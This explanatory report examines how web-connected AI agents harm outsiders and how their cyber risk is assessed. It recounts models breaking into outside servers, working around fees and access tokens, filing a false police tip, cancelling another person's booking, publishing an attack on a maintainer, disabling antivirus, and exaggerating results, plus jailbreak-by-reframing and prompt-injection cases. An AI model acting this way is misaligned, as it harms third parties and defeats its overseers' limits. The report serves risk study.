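# How AI agents with open web access can harm outsiders, and how their cyber risk is assessed

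## Agents, web access and threat models

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools to carry out a task over many steps, without a person approving each one. People use agents to write code, research purchases, book travel and probe computer systems for weaknesses. Most of these jobs go better with internet access, which also lets an agent reach people and firms that have nothing to do with the job. It can write to them, fill in their forms, buy from them or break into their servers. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that during an internal test its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models and data. Judging such dangers before a model's release requires terms from both computer security and AI model testing.

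### What an agent consists of

The word "agent" has no settled definition, as *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives a workable one in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). It defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools and some discretion in using them. The model on its own only produces text, and the scaffolding, which many developers call the harness, turns some of that text into actions. Tools are the things the agent can operate, such as a command line, a search engine or a browser. Credentials are a fourth component, and they matter a good deal to outsiders. They are the passwords, access tokens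 and card numbers that determine whose name the agent acts in.

In each cycle of the loop, the harness sends the model the user's instruction, a description of the available tools and a record of the steps so far. The model writes some reasoning and then a request in a fixed format, for example to fetch a web page. The harness checks the request against any permissions that apply, carries it out and adds the result to the record. The cycle repeats with the longer record until the model produces a final answer or the harness reaches a limit.

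The Frontier Model Forum regards the harness as a natural place for monitoring and enforcement because every action passes through it. But a fetched page enters the same record as the user's instruction, so text written by a stranger can steer what the agent does next. The agent's mistakes also have effects outside the conversation. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, point out that an agent's reasoning errors turn into wrong actions, and that a flawed plan may run to completion before anyone notices.

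Developers can limit an agent's access to credentials. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, part of the manual for its coding agent Claude Code, describes a proxy that keeps the user's real token for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, outside the agent's machine. The agent gets a limited credential, which the proxy replaces with the real token, and it can send changes only to the branch of code it is working on. The manual also warns users against putting keys in the environment's settings, where any command the agent runs could read them.

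### Degrees of web access

Web access comes in degrees, and the lowest is none. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists no access as the default for cloud tasks in Codex, its coding agent, although the scripts that set up the machine beforehand have full access. An agent without a connection can harm outsiders only through what people later do with its work, for instance if a company ships faulty code the agent wrote. However, a setting called "None" can still allow some traffic. In Claude Code, GitHub operations still go through a separate proxy under that setting, and any connectors to other services that the user has switched on still work because their traffic runs through Anthropic's servers.

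The next degree of access lets an agent download packages, which are ready-made pieces of code, from public collections called registries. Claude Code's default setting permits registries, GitHub and some cloud providers' toolkits, and GitHub puts its own coding agent behind a firewall that allows a similar list of sites. At this degree, the agent's requests reach machines that other people run. Many of the listed sites also accept contributions, so an agent that has an account on one and can send data to it could publish code that strangers then install. The restriction also depends on software that may have flaws. In the July 2026 test, OpenAI had limited its models to installing packages through a proxy, but they reached the open internet through a flaw in the proxy that its maker didn't know about.

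Stored pages come third. OpenAI's *Web search* describes a "cached" mode in which the agent searches saved copies of web pages without accessing the live internet, and cannot read pages that are missing from the store. This involves less contact with outsiders than a package download, because the site's owner never receives a request. But it lets the agent learn more about them, such as who works at a firm, which software it uses, and what it has published by accident. To do harm with that knowledge, the agent needs another tool or a person who acts on its findings.

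An agent with an approved list of live sites contacts those sites, and even reading a page sends information to the site. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that the site receives the full address requested and commonly logs it, so an address can carry private data out. How much the agent can change on a listed site depends on the kinds of request it may make. Codex users can restrict it to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which normally only retrieve information. If they also allow POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE, the agent can submit forms and change or delete records where the site allows it.

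A full browser extends this to nearly any site a person could visit. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduced a leaked copy of the instructions for Operator, an early browsing agent from OpenAI. The instructions required the user's confirmation before the last step of any task with "external side effects", including purchases, deletions, appointments, messages and account changes. This list is a reasonable summary of what the browser adds. Many of these actions involve other people or businesses, such as a restaurant that holds a table or a stranger who gets an email.

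The broadest level of access combines unrestricted traffic with accounts and money. The agent can write programs that contact any address directly, including machines that have no web page, at a pace no person could match. Accounts let it act under an established name, and money lets it rent servers or pay people. Whether it could then break into a well-defended company depends on its skill rather than its access. Some controls may remain. For example, Anthropic routes even its "Full" setting through a proxy that limits the rate of requests and records the hosts they go to.

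An agent's real access can differ from these settings. Anthropic's models also entered outside systems during testing in 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. There also seems to be no good count of agents with the upper degrees of access. In January 2026, NIST was still asking the public whether agents were widely deployed on the open internet and how to track their traffic there.

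### Third parties

A third party, or outsider, is a person or organisation that an agent affects but that did not build it, does not run it and did not agree to be tested by it. This definition is wider than some used in the industry. The Frontier Model Forum uses "third party entities" for merchants, host sites and others that an agent deals with directly. The definition here also includes people who have never dealt with the agent, such as a patient whose records are on a server it breaks into.

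Users of an agent can protect themselves, though they may fail to do so. They choose the network setting, grant and withdraw permissions, and can read the log afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum observes that the potential damage from a failure scales with the trust and permissions the user has granted. This is partly reassuring for users, but it means that the danger to outsiders depends on the choices of someone they don't know.

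The outsider may also have no idea that an agent is involved. Tang and Saadé list this among the main unsolved problems of agents on the internet: working out who or what is acting, and on whose behalf. Hugging Face had detected the July attack, contained it and announced it publicly in the week before OpenAI named its own models as the source. Finally, users accept some risk because they want the task done, whereas an outsider usually gets nothing from it. (A shop that sells to a shopping agent does gain a sale, so the line is not perfectly clean.)

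Much of the published guidance on agent security focuses on risks to the user. OpenAI lists four risks of switching on internet access: hidden instructions in web pages, leaks of code or secrets, malicious or vulnerable software, and material under restrictive licences. It presents them all as dangers to the customer's own environment. NIST did ask how developers manage interactions with people who are not using the agent, but told respondents to leave out the misuse of agents for cyberattacks. Limiting an agent to a short list of approved sites also protects outsiders, largely as a by-product, and they lose that protection when a customer removes the list to get more work done.

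### Threat models

A threat model is a structured account of how harm could come about. NIST's glossary defines threat modeling as a form of risk assessment that models the attack and defence sides of a system, a piece of data or an environment. In NIST's guide to risk assessment, as outlined on the website of ICANN (the body that coordinates internet domain names), a threat source with some capability, intent and choice of target starts an event, which exploits a vulnerability and causes an adverse impact.

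A threat model for an agent can conveniently be divided into six parts. The source is whoever or whatever starts the harm, and the target is whoever suffers it. Access covers the connections, accounts and money the agent can reach. The path is the sequence of steps from source to target, the capability is the skill those steps require, and the consequence is the damage and any limit on its size. Here are two threat models for an imaginary shopping agent that holds a payment card.

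| Part | The agent's own mistake | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Source | No attacker; a user asks for a scarce toy and adds that it must not fail to arrive | A fraudster with a page on a marketplace |
| Target | Small shops that stock the toy | The cardholder |
| Access | Full browser, payment card, the user's email account | The same |
| Path | The agent orders from twenty shops and cancels nineteen orders | The agent treats text on the page as an instruction and buys the fraudster gift vouchers |
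| Capability | Completing checkout forms and keeping track of many orders | Completing a checkout form; for the fraudster, writing text that misleads the agent |
| Consequence | Stock tied up, fees and refunds for the shops | A loss up to the card's limit |

Neither case involves any hacking. The card's limit caps the cardholder's loss but does little to protect the shops, since each cancellation frees money for another order. The left-hand column also has no entry for "intent", a standard property of the source in the NIST chain, which the outline applies to attacks by adversaries. An assessor who begins by asking who the attacker is could therefore miss this case. NIST's 2026 request does cover it, because alongside attacks on agents and deliberately planted backdoors, the request includes models that cause damage by pursuing the wrong objective without anyone having tampered with them.

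### Capability, propensity and risk

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a definition of capability from philosophy, under which a system that would reliably succeed at something if it "tried" has the capability to do it. The framework also separates having a capability from displaying it, so a model that fails a hacking test may lack the skill or may have it but not have shown it in that test.

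A propensity is what an agent tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, define propensities as systematic tendencies in behaviour and give them a mathematical form. They start from a standard model in educational testing, in which the chance of success at a task is

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b the difficulty of the task and a the sharpness of the transition between failing and succeeding. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes one half where θ equals b. On this model, more ability never hurts. A tendency can be too weak or too strong, so for propensities the researchers replace the single difficulty with a band from b₁ to b₂ and multiply two curves:

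P = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)).

θ is now the strength of the tendency, and A scales the peak to 1. The paper's example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance of $30 is worth the most on average, at $15. A very cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one takes the chance at $500, so both do worse on average. If b₂ goes to infinity, too much of the tendency no longer hurts performance, and the formula becomes the one for ability again.

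The band works rather well for agents that do security work. An agent hired to test a client's network has to attack that network but no others. It fails the client if it is too reluctant to attack and harms outsiders if it is too ready to, so only the upper edge of the band matters to outsiders.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested the method on six families of models, using prompts to raise or lower four tendencies, including risk aversion and answering beyond one's knowledge. Propensity and capability together predicted results better than either did alone. The purpose-built tests were easy multiple-choice questions, which are very different from an agent's work on a live network. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, supplies questions for 28 propensities, from conscientiousness to Machiavellianism. Its settings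 include cybersecurity, but readiness to attack outsiders is not among the 28 propensities. The questions also need work. When a second model judged which levels of a tendency should lead to the right answer, it matched the intended range exactly for only 30.5% of the questions, though it came within one level at both ends for 83.2%.

A finding from September 2026 illustrates a model's propensity to take offensive actions, as distinct from its capability. Anthropic edited the record of one of its incidents to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. The edit tested whether better evidence of real victims would restrain the model, while leaving its skills unchanged.

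Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its size. The likelihood depends on an agent's capability, its propensity to overstep, its access, and the number of tasks it runs. An agent that oversteps once in 100,000 tasks would cause ten incidents a day on average if it ran a million tasks daily, but none would reach an outsider directly if the agent had no connection beyond its own machine. Capability also affects the size of the harm, because a more skilled agent gets further once it has overstepped.

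Regulators have adopted the distinction. According to a summary by Georgetown University's CSET, the EU's code of practice for AI developers requires them to examine a model's capabilities, its propensities and its "affordances", roughly the access and tools around it. But *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that current tests were not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. A test that finds no sign of one is therefore a reason to lower an estimate of risk, but not to zero.

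### Security terms

A vulnerability is a weakness in a system, and an exploit is a working method of using one to gain access or control. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about, so defenders have no fix to install. The flaw in OpenAI's package proxy was a zero-day. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services they already trust, such as a poisoned package in a public registry. Lateral movement means going from the first machine an intruder enters to others on the same network. OpenAI's models did this inside the company's research environment until they reached a machine with internet access. An out-of-scope action is one an agent takes against a system or person outside its assigned task, whether or not it involves hacking.

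Testers measure hacking skill mainly with two kinds of exercise. In a capture-the-flag task, or CTF, the agent must retrieve a hidden piece of text from a target system. A cyber range is a simulated network where the agent must carry out a multi-step attack. Released products often include a cyber classifier, a filter separate from the model that blocks harmful hacking requests or actions. Developers may leave this filter off during tests to see the model's full ability, as OpenAI did in July. Anthropic's models also ran without classifiers or the usual monitoring in the tests that led to its incidents, but they kept their safety training, so any restraint they showed had to come from the model itself.

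## The harms outsiders can suffer

Harm from an agent can affect an outsider's private data, systems and records, services, money, reputation, time and trust, or physical safety. Break-ins such as the one at Hugging Face drew most of the attention in 2026. But an agent can also cause each kind of harm by doing things any website visitor can do, such as filling in a form or posting a comment, which take far less skill than hacking. The table gives an imagined example of each kind of harm.

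| What the agent damages | Without a break-in | With a break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | It posts a file that contains a stranger's details | It copies a customer database |
| Integrity of systems and records | It enters false information in a public form | It alters stored records |
| Availability of services | It sends a small site more requests than the site can handle | It shuts down a server |
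| Money | It reserves goods and then cancels | It redirects payments |
| Reputation | It publishes an accusation | It posts from the victim's own account |
| Time and trust | It sends messages that someone has to read and check | It leaves a firm unsure which of its machines are safe |
| Physical safety | It sends a false report to an emergency service | It interferes with the controls of a water plant |

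### False and altered records

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers incidents on real websites, some of which belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. The company sorts its models' actions into four categories: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, getting around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on their own web access.

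The best-known case involved no hacking. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. On 18 July it reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved killings. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reproduces what the model submitted through the site's form. It wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page gave no description of a perpetrator. It also asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields empty.

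Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms in general. The ban on destructive submissions did not clearly cover a false witness statement, because such a statement doesn't destroy anything on the server. Rules that list forbidden operations generally have this weakness, since submitting a form is harmless when signing up for a newsletter but serious when reporting to the police.

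The damage was small. According to the Associated Press story *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026), the police found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. They learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. Had the filter let it through, a detective might have spent time on it, or a passer-by might have come under suspicion. Anthropic, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, said the model seems to have been producing example content rather than trying to mislead anyone. That matters for judging the model's motives, but the tip would have been just as false either way. The Associated Press story also mentions a second case, in which a model submitted forms on an unnamed government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

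An agent can also change a record that someone else depends on. *Claude-Powered Agent Exploits Australian Gym API* (Jungco, August 2026) reported that an agent running on Claude had used a flaw in a gym's booking system and removed a member from a waiting list. The security company Aikido then built a mock booking site to recreate the incident, according to ClawBeat's *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit* (2026). The site's server did not enforce the seven-day booking limit that the site displayed, or check who owned a booking before cancelling it. Claude Opus 4.6 got past the limit in nine of ten runs, and in two of those it then cancelled another member's confirmed booking.

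Ten runs on a site built to contain the flaws cannot establish how often this happens at real gyms. Aikido had also switched off the model's extended reasoning, which may have affected the result. Still, the model had its usual safety training and was doing an ordinary errand, with no malicious instruction. Whether the result counts as a break-in depends partly on the definition, since the server accepted every request, but a member lost a booking either way.

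### Money and private data

Two of Anthropic's October cases involved data that an outsider had restricted. Bot Mutiny recounts that, during a researcher's statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 found a token in a state agency's public dashboard and used it to search the agency's database without paying the required fee. On another occasion, the model found working tokens in the settings of a local government's property map and sent requests directly to the server behind the map. Claude Mythos Preview went further when it could not reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a flaw in the university's server and ran commands there, which would ordinarily count as a break-in.

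Anthropic describes most of this behaviour as "persistence", meaning that when a restriction prevents a model from completing its task, the model works around it instead of stopping. Users often want agents to be persistent. But site owners use fees and access controls to set the terms on which strangers may use their sites, and an agent that works around them overrides the owner's decision.

Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than its models' break-ins during security tests, which it had disclosed in July and September. To its knowledge, none of the cases involved customer data. Others cannot easily check this assessment because the company withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request. In a statement quoted by Bot Mutiny, Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a laboratory that works on AI oversight, welcomed the disclosure but argued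 that it showed the need for independent verification.

There is little evidence that agents commit fraud on their own initiative. Android Authority's *Claude hacked three real companies* mentions that Claude Mythos 5 tried to obtain money to pay for a phone number during one of the security tests. In most fraud involving AI, a person with criminal intent directs the system. But an agent can cost people money without committing fraud, as when the imaginary shopping agent cancelled nineteen orders. A small business might struggle to recover the loss from a customer who didn't know what the agent was doing.

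An agent can leak outsiders' private data without breaking into anything, because users hold so much of other people's information. *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (Chan, 2026) describes an agent that uploaded files to the internet without asking the user, so that it could cite them in a browser. OpenAI found this behaviour during training or testing, and Chan mentions no victim. If an agent did the same with a lawyer's or a doctor's files, the clients or patients would bear much of the harm.

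A break-in usually exposes more data at once. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a company's live database that held several hundred rows. However it happens, a leak is harder to reverse than most of the other harms here, because nobody can reliably recall a copied medical record. The gym, by contrast, can put its member back on the waiting list.

### Reputation, time and trust

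The clearest case of harm to a person's reputation involves matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Volunteers maintain it, and programmers download it about 130 million times a month. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) recounts how, in February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a change to the code. The change answered a request for a small speed improvement, which the project had labelled as a good first task for newcomers. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, closed the proposal, and the account replied with a link to a blog post that attacked him by name.

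According to The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected*, the agent, called MJ Rathbun, researched Shambaugh's background before it published the attack on his character. The post accused him of "gatekeeping" and presented the rejection as prejudice against AI contributors. But matplotlib's policy for all new code required the involvement of a person who could show that they understood the changes.

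The agent needed only a GitHub account, a place to publish and public information about its target. Shambaugh could answer on his own blog, and much of the coverage took his side. A teacher or shopkeeper with no audience might have no such remedy if a similar post came up whenever someone searched for their name. The case also led to a second false publication. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reported that Ars Technica, a technology news site, withdrew an article about the affair because it contained quotes that an AI tool had made up.

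How independently the agent acted is uncertain. 404 Media called it an "alleged AI agent" and pointed to Moltbook, a social network for agents where people had posted while posing as AI. The damage to Shambaugh is the same either way, but if a person told the agent to write the post, the case is closer to harassment with a new tool and is weaker evidence about what agents do on their own.

Before the post appeared, a surge of low-quality contributions made with coding agents was already straining matplotlib volunteers' ability to review code, according to Shambaugh, quoted in jmason.ie's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). Each proposal may be well meant, but someone still has to read it closely enough to find out whether it works, and plausible-looking code can take longer to reject than obvious nonsense. The policy of human involvement protects reviewers' time, but it also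 adds a step for honest beginners.

Fake accounts damage trust more directly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a security exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute's own report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), adds that the model created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project. Maintainers of open-source projects rely on strangers' comments to judge whether a change is useful and safe. A maintainer who suspects that several commenters are one agent has to discount comments from real users as well.

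### Availability and physical safety

Agents can overload a website without attacking it. Every request takes some of the server's time, and a search or a booking generally takes more than a fixed page served from a stored copy. The best evidence comes from crawlers, simpler programs that collect pages in bulk, often to train AI models. In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that the bandwidth it used for multimedia downloads had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of such programs. Large numbers of agents running errands would probably burden small sites in a similar way, but this is a projection from what crawlers have done.

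Physical harm through infrastructure is also a projection; none of the incidents described above injured anyone. In the usual scenario, an agent enters the control system of a power grid or water plant, which would require both hacking skill and knowledge of the equipment. Attacking ordinary office computers would be easier and could also lead to physical harm. For example, an agent that disabled a hospital's appointment or laboratory systems could delay treatment without touching a medical device.

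An agent could also harm outsiders without a break-in. The Philadelphia tip concerned an old case and went into a queue with a spam filter, so the police had time to ignore it. An emergency service that receives a report of a fire or a gunman has much less time to check it. A false report could send armed officers to someone's home or keep an ambulance from a patient who needs it.

### What changes the scale

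People also send false tips and badly written code. Agents can do so in greater numbers, partly because an operator can start a hundred copies almost as easily as one. The copies share the same training and therefore tend to make the same mistakes. If the chance of a harmful act in one run is p, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one such act in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing something harmful in each run, a short test may well show nothing wrong, but a thousand runs give a 63% chance of at least one harmful act. At the rate of 2 in 10 from Aikido's mock gym, which is a very rough estimate, ten runs give an 89% chance.

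An agent's speed increases the number of outsiders that a single run can affect. Axios reported that one of Anthropic's models scanned roughly 9,000 targets during the security tests. Speed also leaves less time for anyone to step in. A person writing to 500 firms will probably get a complaint before finishing, whereas an agent could finish before anyone has read the first message.

The low cost of each attempt matters most for spam and unwanted contributions. Suppose an agent can produce a code proposal for 50 cents and a volunteer needs 20 minutes to review it. A hundred proposals then cost the operator $50 and take volunteers more than 33 hours to review. The operator profits even if the project accepts only one or two, so rejection does little to discourage the operator from sending another hundred. Fraud can likewise be profitable at a very low success rate if attempts are cheap enough.

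A single act by an agent can harm many outsiders when it affects a service they share. During one of the tests, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to Python's public registry. Android Authority reports that the package stayed online for roughly an hour, that 15 systems downloaded and ran it, and that it exposed a security company's credentials. As in any supply-chain attack, the agent did not have to find each system itself. Many small businesses also rent the same booking, payment or email software, so a flaw in one product can expose the customers of all of them. Sharing also makes repair easier, because the registry can remove a bad package for everyone at once.

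### Telling an agent from a person

An outsider who wants to object to an agent's actions must first know that an agent was involved. A website receives the network address a request came from, whatever the visitor typed, and a line of text naming the visitor's browser, which the sender can set to almost anything. An agent that operates a full browser produces much the same traffic as a person using that browser, and an agent on its owner's laptop also shares the owner's network address.

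The signs people rely on to identify AI agents are weak. Willison inferred that crabby-rathbun ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness, partly from the crab, shrimp and lobster emoji in its profile, which are a running joke among OpenClaw users. The Philadelphia site's filter classed the false tip as spam, but the police did not know that an AI model had written it. Mistaking a person for an AI also does harm. A maintainer who takes a beginner's awkward English for a machine's output may turn away a real contributor.

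An outsider may also have trouble finding the agent's operator, because several parties can be involved. One company may have trained the model, another written the harness and a third rented out the server, while a fourth party gave the agent its task. The model's developer might have logs that would identify the operator, but the outsider doesn't know which developer to ask. Even a developer may take a long time to notice. Bot Mutiny, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic discovered the July tip on 28 September. If an agent runs on downloadable model weights on someone's own computer, there may be no company with logs.

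The simplest proposal is for agents to disclose in their messages and web requests that they are AI systems. This would take almost no effort and would help people who receive emails or code from well-run agents. But anyone can omit the disclosure or make a false one. For example, a person could pose as a well-known company's agent to get past a site's checks.

Cryptographic signatures address the false statements. An agent's operator holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. The agent's software signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature against the public key. A valid signature shows that the request came from someone who holds the secret key. Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, have been drafting such a scheme, called Web Bot Auth.

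A signature identifies a key, which helps a victim only if the key can be traced to somebody responsible. More ambitious proposals would therefore tie each agent to a registered operator and a contact for complaints, much as a number plate is tied to a car's registered keeper. A registrar could keep the operator's name from the public and release it only under set conditions, which would protect users with good reasons for privacy, such as someone who sends an agent to look up a medical condition.

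Signed requests would have helped much more in some of the cases above than in others. The Philadelphia site could have refused tips from agents or put them in a separate queue, and the police could have traced the false tip to Anthropic without waiting for a call. Matplotlib could have applied its rule to signed contributions automatically, and Shambaugh would have had someone to complain to about the post. Signatures would have helped the gym little, because the flaw was that its system didn't check who owned a booking.

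No such scheme can force a malicious operator to take part. An unsigned agent would still look like a person, and anyone who stole a key would look like a legitimate operator. Websites could demand proof that unsigned visitors are human, but this would burden everybody and shut out some people who lack the right documents or devices. If sites mostly use signatures to block agents, operators do better by not signing, so identification will probably work only where signed agents get something in return, such as faster access or permission to make bookings.

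## Agents directed or hijacked by attackers

An operator who intends harm has no reason to identify their agent or leave a contact for complaints. Some attackers run their own agents, while others take over someone else's, usually by leaving instructions where the agent will read them. In its report *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, Irregular, a company that tests the hacking skills of AI models, calls an agent an attack vector when an attacker exploits its access to reach something else, and a threat actor when it takes offensive actions that neither its designers nor an attacker told it to take. Several models did the latter in 2026 when they chose real targets themselves.

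An attack can combine an attacker's direction with harmful steps the agent chooses itself. In one of Irregular's simulations, an intruder in a company's chat system asked the company's backup agent to download a file that was in fact malware. Antivirus software blocked the download. The agent's instructions called downloads urgent and told it not to accept errors, but they did not mention security. According to Irregular, an agent in this position would probably give up in most runs, but in one run it switched off the protection, which nobody had asked it to do, and downloaded the file.

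### From adviser to operator

A model can act as an adviser, explaining a flaw or drafting a phishing email while a person does the rest, or as an operator, running the commands itself. The "vibe hacking" that Anthropic identified in June 2025 fell between the two. Attackers used Claude during break-ins but still directed the work closely.

Three months later the company detected a campaign in which people did much less of the work. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. People chose the organisations, and the group's software split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and passed them to copies of Claude Code. Each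 job looked legitimate by itself, and the operators claimed to work for security firms running defensive tests.

Claude mapped the networks, found flaws, wrote and tested exploits, collected credentials, moved between machines and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. Human operators approved the move from scanning to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

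Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The figure measures effort, and two minutes of human approval may matter more than hours of scanning. Anthropic based this estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of requests to its own model. Those requests are good evidence of what the attackers asked Claude to do, but they give little information about what the attackers did elsewhere.

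The document also names no victims and lists no indicators of compromise (network addresses, file fingerprints and similar traces that help other defenders look for the same intruder). Several security researchers objected at the time. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, pointed out the missing indicators and argued that the techniques were ordinary and detectable with existing tools. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get models to work so reliably when the same models frustrated everyone else.

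The two sides disagree less about novelty than they seem to, since Anthropic also found that the group relied mostly on standard open-source tools. Anthropic had notified the authorities and affected organisations, which helps those organisations but does not give outside researchers the missing evidence they need to check its account. By September 2026 the company was publishing indicators for several of the groups it reported on.

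A campaign from early 2026 left far better evidence. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, by the malware research group OALABS, describes an intruder who installed Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on a hacked server and attacked other targets from there. The server's owner copied the intruder's working directory and gave it to the researchers. It held records of more than 1,000 sessions, including the prompts, the tools used and the models' reasoning, and documented breaches of at least 14 companies.

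This attacker seems to have had little skill. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), the attacker usually gave orders as vague as "recon this". Claude then researched the target's exposed services, looked for likely flaws, wrote exploit code, checked that the access worked and collected data. It also wrote a report on each successful break-in, estimating in dollars what the stolen data might bring. Most of the models' refusals came at this stage. But across all the sessions Claude refused on policy grounds only nine times and Codex once, and the attacker overcame most of the refusals by recasting the work as an authorised test.

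The attacker caused most of the failures. At one point the attacker asked Claude to help edit a résumé that contained a full name, location and education history. The logs contain no confirmation that any of the break-ins made money, though a later sale might not appear in them. A company whose data an amateur has copied must still investigate the breach and warn its customers, even if the amateur never sells the data.

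The security company Sysdig considers an operation it named JADEPUFFER to be the first in which a language model ran ransomware from start to finish. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, describes how the agent attacked two machines. It entered the first through a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and searched that machine for passwords and keys. It then attacked a production server that held a database and the configuration settings for a company's services. The agent created an administrator account there, encrypted 1,342 configuration items, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. Finally, it began deleting whole databases.

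Clark bases the case for autonomy partly on the agent's code, more than 600 separate pieces with comments explaining why it was taking each step, and also on its speed. When a login to the new administrator account failed, the agent worked out the likely cause and sent a 15-line correction 31 seconds later, faster than a person could plausibly have typed it. But a person could have set the goal, and Sysdig could not see the agent's instructions or tell where it got the password for the production server. If the operator supplied the password, a person chose the victim. In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, Scholes (2026) quotes Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, whose view is that an unskilled person was still directing the model.

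Two details suggest that the Langflow machine was a decoy for studying attackers. Clark mentions text planted on it, and the attacker came back within weeks and found the same flaw open. What Sysdig knows about the production server comes from code captured on that machine, so the agent's commands are better documented than the damage they did.

The agent printed the encryption key on the screen once and never saved it, so the victim could not have recovered the data even by paying. The payment address is a working wallet, but it also appears as an example throughout Bitcoin's documentation, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data. According to a comment in the code, the agent had backed up the databases before deleting them, but Clark found no evidence of a backup. A more competent criminal would have been less destructive, since extortion works better if victims who pay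 get their files back.

The operator also improved quickly. Clark (2026) reports in *JADEPUFFER evolves* that the same contact address appeared in July in a purpose-built ransomware program that targets AI models and their training data. The program locks its key so that the attacker can retrieve it but the victim can't.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes similar divisions of labour in operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some ran for hours or days with little supervision, but people still mostly selected the targets, reviewed the results and turned the thefts into money. Several of the most serious breaches came from operations where a person directed every step. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they cannot show how common each arrangement is, but they do suggest that autonomy is a poor guide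 to the damage from any one attack. Autonomy mainly makes attacks cheaper, so small firms that were never worth a skilled hacker's time may become worth attacking.

### Hijacked agents

In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into a web page, an email or a file that somebody else's agent may read. If the agent follows them, the attacker can use whatever access the user has given the agent.

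Ordinary software can keep data apart from instructions. For example, a well-written program sends a database the command and the customer's name through separate channels, so the database treats the name as a name even if it looks like a command. A language model reads everything through one channel, so a fetched page enters the same record as the user's request. The harness can mark where the page begins, and training can teach the model to give such text less authority. These measures make the model less likely to follow a planted sentence, but they don't rule it out, because the model processes the marks in the same way as everything else it reads.

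A blanket rule against following instructions in data would not work, because users often want agents to act on what they read. For example, a user who asks an agent to install a program from its online guide wants it to follow the guide, and a user who asks it to deal with an inbox may want it to send a colleague a file they requested. The agent has to judge whether each instruction fits what its user wants, and an attacker can write one that seems to fit.

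In August 2025, Anthropic tested its browser agent against planted instructions in 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded in 23.6% of cases without the company's new defences and in 11.2% with them. In November, it reported a rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 with further defences, in a different test with a simulated attacker that could adapt its methods. This is a big improvement, though the two figures are not directly comparable. A low success rate is also less of an obstacle to an attacker who can reach many agents with one page.

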